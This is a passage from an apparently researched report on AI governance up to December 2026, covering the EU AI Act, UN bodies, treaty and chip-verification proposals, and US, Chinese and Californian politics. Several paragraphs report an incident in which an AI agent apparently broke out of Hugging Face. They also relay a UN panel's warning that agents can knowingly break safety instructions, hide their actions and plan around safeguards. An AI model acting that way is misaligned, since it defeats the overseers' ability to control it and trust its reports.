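While the AI Office was preparing to use its new powers, the EU was delaying other parts of the Act. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

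The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. The official text shows no change to the 10^25 threshold, and enforcement began in August as planned. The EU therefore delayed its rules on AI in hiring and lending while those on catastrophic risk went ahead. This seems to support Bender and Gebru's objection to talk of extinction, but it is poor evidence that such talk caused the delay. The high-risk rules affected far more companies, many of which had lobbied for a delay, and the technical standards they needed to comply were late.

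### Too much for European firms, or too slow for a dangerous model

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend the Act's main duties for two years, including those for general-purpose models. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were making it harder for Europe to compete. Their complaint has some merit for newcomers. If the tests, outside evaluators and reports cost $3 million per model, they would add about 21% to the cost of a model that took $14 million to train, but only 1% to that of a $300 million model. The maximum fine is also proportionally larger for small firms, because it stays at €15 million for any firm with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of that amount.

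Most European companies, though, build on other people's models and have none of the systemic-risk duties. They may benefit from the Act, because it entitles them to information about the model they are buying. Mistral signed the Code within weeks of asking for the suspension. If the threshold catches too many cheap models, the Commission must adjust it as technology changes, and can do so without reopening the Act. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would spare the $14 million model, but it could let through a smaller model with dangerous abilities.

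Critics who worry about safety have a more serious complaint, that officials may act too late. In November 2026 Stuart Russell, two MEPs and several campaign groups sent EU leaders an open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much compute a company has used. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen promised more testing capacity, but only by 2027.

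The response to the summer's incidents supports the critics. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July, and nearly five months later the Commission was still reading the companies' answers. In June, the US Commerce Department had made Anthropic take two models offline within hours. An EU order, like a British one, could not stop a model from running abroad, and a company that ignored it might simply decide to pay the fine.

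The Commission's defenders can reply that acting faster can mean weaker protections for companies. Unlike the June letter to Anthropic, the European procedure lets a company see the evidence, respond to it and appeal to a court. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* sets out these rights, which have applied since 10 August 2026. They mainly protect companies against unjustified fines, and the Act does not require the Commission to finish proceedings over a fine before asking a developer to withdraw a model. The Commission could therefore act faster in an emergency than it did in the autumn, if its staff recognised the danger in time.

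The European rules may also prevent some harm without officials having to issue an order. A company that must give officials a written case for each model's safety has a reason to test it before release, and a potential fine of hundreds of millions of euros is harder to ignore than a broken promise. This works best on a company that wants European customers and still controls its model. The Act offers much less protection against a model that has already escaped or that a company never intends to sell.

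## The United Nations and proposals for a treaty

Many who warned about extinction wanted a treaty or an international authority because no government can switch off a model that runs abroad. By December 2026 the United Nations had set up a scientific panel and a discussion forum on AI, but no international body could inspect a frontier developer or order it to stop.

### The requests of 2023 and 2024

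In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an authority modelled on the IAEA. Three weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he favoured the idea of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but added that only member states could create one.

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, an open letter signed by Yoshua Bengio and others called for a treaty that would set a worldwide limit on the compute used to train any model, lower the limit as algorithms improved, and create a commission to check compliance. The treaty would also set up a joint laboratory for safety research, modelled on the European physics centre CERN. That November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set out a draft text that would ban training above an agreed limit. The draft also provided for emergency plans, a commitment to avoid an AI arms race, and an agency to enforce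 the ban.

In February 2024 the Elders, a group of former statesmen and stateswomen founded by Nelson Mandela, published a letter with the Future of Life Institute on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. They called for familiar steps on the first three, such as a pandemic treaty and new talks on nuclear arms. On AI they were less specific, asking leaders only to start building the global governance needed to keep the technology from becoming a "runaway risk".

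The most detailed requests came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and others agreed on five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
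- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out serious cyberattacks by itself;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

Testers can look for most of these behaviours, which makes the list far more useful to lawmakers than the extinction statement. The wording on self-improvement still leaves a gap, because a company could approve a research project once, let AI systems run it for months, and claim that a human had approved every improvement.

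At the next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists turned to what states should do if a model came close to a red line. They wanted national authorities to coordinate through an international body, which would agree on measures such as registering models and setting "tripwires", levels of capability that trigger a response. Developers whose models passed an early-warning level would have to present a strong safety case. The Venice statement also proposed the research funds that Bengio, Hinton and Yao backed that month. Prominent Chinese and American scientists signed the statements, which is evidence that experts from the two countries can agree on the dangers, though none of the signatories could commit a government.

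### How inspectors would check a limit on training

A country that keeps to a treaty will worry that others are cheating, so a limit is useful only if outsiders can check compliance. Most draft treaties limit training compute and, like the Future of Life Institute's 2023 plan, enforce the limit by controlling chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the most complete draft treaties. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored building. People could keep using existing models but could not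 train a new one on the scale of GPT-4, which took roughly 20 times the 10^24 FLOP limit.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared this draft with seven other proposals and divided compliance checking into three tasks: tracking new chips, watching the chips in declared data centres and finding hidden ones.

Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies make the key parts and equipment. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns, and three firms make the fast memory the processors need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

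Watching a declared data centre means confirming that the chips are doing what their owner reports. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely separate ways to do this:

- security features inside the chips, which record what the chips do;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use;
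- protection and rewards for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence services.

A site running 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts for the chips. If the site reports that 4,000 are switched off but the meter still reads 10 megawatts, the report is false. Inspectors can also repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared training run on a computer they trust and check whether the results match. The owner would object to showing rivals its code, so the checking equipment has to confirm the result without revealing the model.

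Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as usable now. Inspections take a lot of labour, though, and an inspector who visits twice a year cannot know what the chips did between visits.

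### Finding a hidden data centre

Hidden data centres are the hardest problem, and a lower limit makes them harder to detect. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

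At a hidden site, one chip doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 29,000 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set the ban at 10^27 FLOP instead, which would take a thousand times as long.

| Hidden H100s | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 9½ months | 790 years |
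| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 9½ months |

A limit of 10^27 operations would be fairly easy to enforce, since someone breaking it would need either a site big enough for satellites to see or a very long time. But it would permit models trained with 50 times as much compute as GPT-4. A limit of 10^24 is much more cautious, but someone could break it in a month in a building that looks like a supermarket.

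Sales records help narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is enough for ten sites with 100,000 chips each, though a site that large would be difficult to hide.

Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, someone breaking the treaty would need only 1/81 as much after four years, so 12 chips could do the work of 1,000. The draft treaty allows anyone to keep 16 without supervision. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into more efficient training, a restriction they admit is "normally a bad idea". Inspectors would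 have to use interviews, informants and intelligence to check what thousands of scientists were working on, and a government could easily abuse such powers. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence in the hands of one company would concentrate power even more, but this argument is persuasive only to someone who already expects superintelligence soon.

Koopmanschap and Barten leave open the political questions of how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and what would happen after a violation was discovered. Scher and colleagues suggest sanctions first and then unspecified means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. Using such means against a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of war the treaty was meant to help prevent.

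### Chips compared with uranium

The comparison with nuclear material works well for AI hardware. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are scarce, hard to make and easy to count, and both have peaceful uses. States have also accepted inspections that once seemed unthinkable. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missiles were and let each other's inspectors visit. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear inspection systems that states have widely adopted.

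Those systems developed from weaker ones that did fail. The IAEA's early inspectors concentrated on the sites that governments had declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a bomb while under inspection, which shocked governments into giving the inspectors more power. Hidden sites were the main weakness of nuclear inspections, as they would be for a compute treaty. Baker concludes that states should build an incomplete system early, so that they can close the gaps quickly once they want to. Governments had time to learn from such failures with nuclear weapons, but a first failure with superintelligence might leave them no chance to recover.

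The comparison with nuclear weapons fails for trained models, because anyone who has one can copy it at almost no cost, while every bomb needs its own plutonium or uranium. A treaty therefore has to stop a dangerous model before somebody trains it, since controlling chips afterwards does much less good. The amount of material needed for a bomb is also fairly stable, and the IAEA has long treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one. Better algorithms, by contrast, can cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability to a third every year. Inspectors also can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is answering students' questions or training a cyberweapon, whereas a laboratory can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is.

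### The UN advisory body's seven recommendations

In October 2023 Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI with 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations. Its final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), came out the following September. The advisers had looked at seven international initiatives on AI, including the declarations from Bletchley and Seoul, and found that 118 countries had joined none of them. They recommended:

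1. an independent scientific panel that would report every year on what AI can do and how dangerous it is;
2. a policy dialogue between governments twice a year;
3. an exchange to bring technical standards on AI together;
4. a network of centres to train officials and researchers;
5. a global fund to help poorer countries get computing power, data and models;
6. a framework for sharing the data used to train AI;
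7. a small AI office inside the UN's own secretariat.

Only the panel, the dialogue and perhaps the standards have much to do with the risk of extinction. The training centres, the fund and the data framework are meant to spread the benefits of AI. They matter greatly to countries that had no part in the earlier initiatives, and could make those countries more willing to accept limits later.

The advisers considered recommending an agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but decided against it. They thought nobody had yet made the case for one, and they saw little appetite among governments for "an expensive new organization". They also doubted the comparison with the IAEA, because nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and they expected AI weapons to be neither. That is a fair description of misusing an existing model, but training a frontier model is still expensive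 and, at the largest scale, hard to hide.

They left open the possibility of creating an agency later. They warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge, and listed developments that might justify starting formal talks: the prospect of AI that nobody could control or contain, systems that nobody could trace to an owner, and signs of superintelligence. For the time being, the scientific panel would watch for such developments.

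### The panel, the dialogue and the warning of September 2026

Governments agreed to create the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted days after the report came out. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

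The panel published preliminary findings shortly before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. According to UN News (2026), Bengio said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. This is weaker than a prediction, because it does not indicate how likely the harm is, and science cannot guarantee the safety of most new technologies.

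In September the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued a more specific warning about the break-in at Hugging Face, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). In it, Bengio said that an unintended goal, the ability to pursue it and a setting that allowed it had all come together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel's simplest explanation was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, future agents may understand their safeguards and plan around them, and stronger safeguards of the same kind may not be enough.

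The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat its uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable. Bengio leads both the panel and the International AI Safety Report, so the panel's warning is not wholly independent of the report. However, the General Assembly appointed the panel's members from every region, and the UN cannot alter their findings.

The break-in arguably meets one of the advisory body's conditions for talks on an agency, since it made uncontainable AI a realistic prospect. But the panel could not recommend such talks because the General Assembly had told it to inform policy without prescribing it.

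### Red lines and a prohibition

A year before that warning, Ressa had asked governments in the General Assembly to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 200 politicians and scientists, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the call. They asked for strong enforcement by an independent body. They gave examples of possible red lines, including AI that copies itself, mass surveillance and AI control of nuclear weapons, but unlike the Beijing scientists they did not settle on particular ones. The long list attracted people with different worries, as the vague extinction statement had, but it left the hardest negotiation, over which red lines to adopt, for later. By early December 2026 governments had not reached an agreement.

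The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a ban on building it. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, according to Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty shows what such a ban might involve. Testers can check whether a finished model copies itself, but nobody can safely test whether a model is superintelligent. The ban therefore has to rely on something measurable before the system is built, such as compute, and will also stop some harmless projects.

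In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) repeated the demand after the summer's incidents and urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, the day of the panel's warning, national leaders headed by those of Norway and Finland published a joint appeal. Counts of the signatories differ. The version on the Finnish president's website, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, with both the president and the prime minister signing for Finland. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, and Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, counted 22.

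The leaders wrote that AI must remain under human direction and control, and made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted testing.
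- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when AI reaches certain capabilities.

The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described the appeal as a call for binding safety measures, but the appeal is not binding. The signatories ask companies for "mandatory" tests, although only governments can make tests mandatory, and the signatories could pass such laws at home without waiting for the UN. The proposed institution would be weaker than the one OpenAI described in 2023. It could call a meeting when a model became dangerous, but the text does not mention a power to inspect a developer or stop a model. Even so, 20 governments were willing to consider an agency, whereas the UN's advisers had found little appetite for one in 2024.

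Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The group therefore lacks both leading AI powers. It does include the Netherlands, the home of ASML, and so has some influence over the supply of chips.

Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' calls that week but wanted every country to act immediately. He called for separate licences to build and to release a model, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to AI that improves itself. Countries would bar companies from their markets if they could not meet basic safety requirements. A large group of countries could do this without American consent, though they would have to accept losing some of the best models.

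### The American refusal

The US government has opposed international control of AI under President Trump. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* records that Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the Security Council in September 2025. He did so again in New Delhi five months later, and Trump repeated the refusal at the General Assembly in September 2026. US policy had been different under Biden. In March 2024, the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, a non-binding text on safe and trustworthy systems that every member state accepted.

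American companies took a different position from President Trump. The day after his speech, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. According to Aguirre, they called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. None of these would require the central control that Kratsios rejected, so the US government could accept them without reversing its position.

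Other countries can write a treaty without the United States, but it would not bind most of the leading developers. The Security Council can impose duties on every state, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. American support alone would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

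### China's proposals and its own rules

China says it wants the UN to lead. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for human control of AI, testing based on levels of risk, and talks at the UN on a new international institution. It also declared that every country has an equal right to develop AI and opposed using technological monopolies to hold others back, a criticism of American controls on chip exports. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI skills. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai.

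These proposals are mainly about access and influence. China has not offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres or to accept a limit on training, and it would find it hard to accept a treaty based on counting chips while the United States restricts which chips it may buy. The two governments have managed one narrow agreement, which includes no means of verification. In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

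At home, China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, earlier than the European Union. A company must pass a security assessment and register before launching a public chatbot that could influence opinion, so officials can keep a model off the market. The rules mainly govern what a chatbot may tell people. An official technical standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that threatens the political system, and sets a minimum refusal rate of 95% for a set of forbidden questions. The 2023 rules do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the Chinese public, so they would not cover a dangerous system inside a laboratory.

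Chinese officials recognise the larger danger. A government-backed safety framework published in September 2025 discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons, but it is not legally binding. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made voluntary commitments similar to those made in Seoul. On extinction-level risk, China has relied on much the same kind of promises as the United States, although it could extend its existing licensing system to cover such risks.

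## Why some calls became law and others did not

The US federal government and China have relied mainly on promises to address extinction-level risk, while the European Union and a few American states have passed laws. The table compares the main responses by whether they are binding, whether they cover the dangers the experts named, and whether anyone can use them to stop a model. The last column shows the number of months from the extinction statement of 30 May 2023 until a rule took legal effect.

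| Response | Binding? | Addresses the dangers named? | Can anyone stop a model? | Months to legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules on public chatbots | Yes | Hardly; mostly about content | Yes, before public launch | Under 3 |
| Biden's executive order | Yes, until January 2025 | Partly; developers reported their test results | No | 5 |
| Summit declarations | No | The first did, later ones less | No | None |
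| Companies' Seoul commitments | No | Yes, but each company sets its limits | Only the company | None |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed | Yes, including most internal use | A court could have | None |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Yes | Yes, but perhaps not inside the laboratory | Yes, once on the market | 26 (38 until enforceable) |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Partly; companies write their own plans | No | 31 |
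| Export directive to Anthropic | Yes, for 18 days | Unclear | Yes | 36 |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Partly, like SB 53 | No | 43 |
| White House accord | No | Yes, in general terms | Only the company | None |
| British frontier bill | Never introduced | No text exists | No | None |
| UN panel and dialogue | No | The panel studies them | No | None |

The AI Act is the only measure now in force that binds frontier developers, covers the dangers experts warned about and lets officials withdraw a model from the market. The two quickest measures were China's rules and Biden's executive order. China's rules came quickly because regulators, who were worried about other harms, had already published a draft in April 2023, before the extinction statement. Biden's order came quickly because it needed no vote in Congress.

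### The *Science* requests in December 2026

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues gave governments a fuller list of requests in May 2024. Two and a half years later, no government had met them all, and there had been no progress on several.

| Request | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| One-third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use | Not met. No government requires it. |
| Fast, well-funded expert institutions | Partly met. Britain's institute has more than 100 specialists, but the US center has $10 million a year and the EU's model evaluators number about 36. |
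| Registration during development, and incident reports | Partly met. Developers must notify the EU within two weeks of reaching its compute threshold. The EU and California require reports of serious incidents. |
| Protection for whistleblowers, and monitoring of supercomputers | Partly met. California protects some safety staff, and EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act. The US duty to report large computing clusters ended with Biden's order. |
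| Access for regulators before release | Mostly voluntary. The EU can demand access to models that its Act covers. |
| Mandatory risk assessment, with the burden of proof on developers | Largely met in the EU, though a developer can release a model without approval. Not met elsewhere. |
| Liability for foreseeable harm | No new law. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, and the SAFE AI Act is a draft. |
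| Rules that tighten automatically with capability | Not met. Trump's June order has a capability trigger, but it leads only to a voluntary review. |
| Readiness to license, restrict or halt exceptionally capable systems | Partly met. The EU can have a model withdrawn, and the US used export law once. Neither licenses development. |

Governments were much more willing to make companies disclose information than to make them spend money on safety, pay for damage or wait for permission.

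### Whether the requests were too vague

The extinction statement proposed no specific measure, and legislators who asked for more detail in spring 2023 heard incompatible advice, so they had to choose whose advice to follow before they could act. The Future of Life Institute wanted a pause, Sam Altman wanted a licensing agency, IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, and Timnit Gebru and her colleagues wanted attention to harms that were already happening.

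Some later proposals were specific and still failed, so vagueness is a poor explanation for what happened. SB 1047 was a fully drafted bill with definitions, deadlines and fines, and Newsom vetoed it. Labour's manifesto promise was narrow, covering only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, but ministers produced no bill.

The rival camps also moved closer together. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations sent a letter to Senate leaders. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen, which mostly work on present harms. They asked for binding safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and no federal override of stronger state laws. By early December, the Senate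 had still passed no general law on frontier models.

The last item in the letter involves a conflict that did cause delay. Many Republicans and companies would accept federal rules only if those rules replaced state laws, which is called preemption, while many Democrats and safety groups would not accept that condition. One version of Lori Trahan's bill lost support over preemption, and the other lost its Republican co-author.

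### Lobbyists in Washington

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O’Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 1,332 federal lobbyists working on AI in 2022, 2,210 in 2023, 3,101 in 2024 and 3,570 in 2025. About a quarter of all federal lobbyists worked on AI at least occasionally in 2025. Companies and trade associations did 82% of the hiring that year. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 AI lobbyists, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55.

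Tanglis and O'Grady believe this surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but their count cannot establish that. It includes anyone who mentioned AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles even once in a year, so a lobbyist asking about AI in hospital billing counts as much as one fighting a frontier bill. Legislative activity also attracts lobbyists, and members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

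Spending on AI lobbying is large by the standards of AI oversight. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) reported that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. Project On Government Oversight found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Their spending in those three months was three-quarters of what the federal center that tests frontier models receives in a year. Meta spent another $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

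Lobbying explains what the laws contain better than it explains whether they passed. SB 1047 became weaker after developers and investors objected, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act also lost provisions before they reached a governor. In Brussels, the industry had most of the meetings with senior officials and the support of three large member states, but the rules still passed and remain binding. British ministers seem to have needed little persuading, because they already feared losing investment and annoying the Trump administration.

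Nor did the companies all want the same thing. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had disagreed about SB 1047.

### The two AI camps in the 2026 midterms

That split carried over into elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million and campaigns for light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were among the other large donors.

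Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that the money not go to elections.

AI companies, executives and investors donated more than $180 million to such groups before the election, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). By 3 November, the AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, including $50.2 million to help Democrats, according to White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026).

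Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York City, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. (Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the race, $21.3 million.) Bores came second, so Leading the Future got the result it wanted despite spending less. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is a poor guide to what voters thought of regulation.

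After June the networks became cautious. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most that Leading the Future spent on one of these races was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost. The cryptocurrency industry ran similar committees. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side the two industries backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

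This money cannot explain why governments did so little in 2023 and 2024, because none of the big AI super PACs existed yet. It may have influenced Congress in 2026 even where nobody spent it, because a member who has watched a super PAC spend millions against a colleague may avoid the subject. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) says that the crypto committees' power rests largely on fear of such spending, and the AI donors copied the crypto industry's methods. If that fear mattered, November's losses should have reduced it.

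Companies have far more people lobbying on AI than campaigners and universities do. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is closer to the truth about lobbying than about the Bores race, where not all of the money was on that side.

### High concern, low priority

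Most Americans say they are worried about AI. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both parties were concerned, at 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

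That last question let people call as many goals important as they liked, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. It didn't show what people put first, which is what politicians need to know. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues they thought would be "MOST important" to Americans choosing how to vote in the midterms. Of those staff, 93% included inflation and the cost of living, and 6% included AI or data centres.

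Staff could have misjudged the voters, and they answered before that summer's incidents, but later polls of voters pointed the same way. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) found for Gallup that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities at the end of October. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI.

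Neither party had much to gain from AI as an issue, either. A party has a reason to keep an issue in the news when voters trust it more on that issue, as they do Democrats on healthcare. In the September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. The Pew Research Center (2026) had found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

Residents could vote directly on data centres, which are built in a particular place and can affect the neighbours' electricity bills. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported on a Gallup poll in May, in which seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their area and 48% opposed it strongly. Stan notes that in November voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. People who wanted a frontier model kept under control had to hope instead that their representative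 would give up something else in exchange.

The low priority voters give AI fits Congress's inaction well. It fits the other cases less well, because legislatures pass many laws that few voters notice. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both became law without deciding an election. Low voter priority lets legislators do nothing at little political risk, and it leaves more of the argument to people who are paid to take part.

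### Expertise and changes of government

A lack of expert staff does not appear to have been the main obstacle to legislation. Britain built the first AI safety institute and still has one of the strongest, yet it has no law on frontier AI. Officials there even treated the institute as a reason for caution, since creating a new regulator might damage the companies' goodwill toward it. The EU passed its law and then struggled to hire people who could enforce it.

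Governments' weak expertise affected what the laws require and slowed enforcement in Europe. When a legislature cannot say how safe a model should be, it tends to ask developers for their own safety plans, as California did on the advice of its expert group.

Elections mainly threatened measures that had never gone through a legislature. Biden's reporting duties lasted less than 15 months because the next president could end them with a signature. The EU also held an election in June 2024, weeks after giving the AI Act final approval, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models survived. Repealing them would take a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both the Parliament and the member states.

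In Britain, changes of leadership both helped and hindered efforts to pass a binding AI law. The 2024 election brought in a party that had promised one, and in 2026 a new prime minister from the same party abolished the department preparing it. In California, the same governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed one frontier AI bill and signed another exactly a year later, so the different outcomes must be due to the bills themselves or to what happened in between.

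### Laws that already existed

Many of the quick cases also differed from the slow ones because officials already had a law or a bill they could use. Biden relied on a statute from the Korean War. The Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic. European legislators added general-purpose models to a bill that had been in negotiation since 2021, and British ministers attached their clause on AI incidents to a cybersecurity bill that was nearly finished.

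Supporters of a new law had to get it through every stage from the beginning. California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. The British bill was never introduced, and the three serious bills in Congress will probably have to start again in January. SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed as separate laws, but only after their sponsors removed any power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

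Laws adapted from other purposes leave gaps. Export rules do little about misuse by Americans, and the AI Act, which began as a law on products, may not cover work inside a laboratory.

### What the 2026 incidents changed

Governments often regulate after a disaster. In autumn 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Within nine months Congress passed a law requiring drug makers to show that a medicine was safe before selling it. Before 2026, people who worried about losing control of AI had no comparable event to point to, only laboratory experiments and arguments about systems that did not yet exist.

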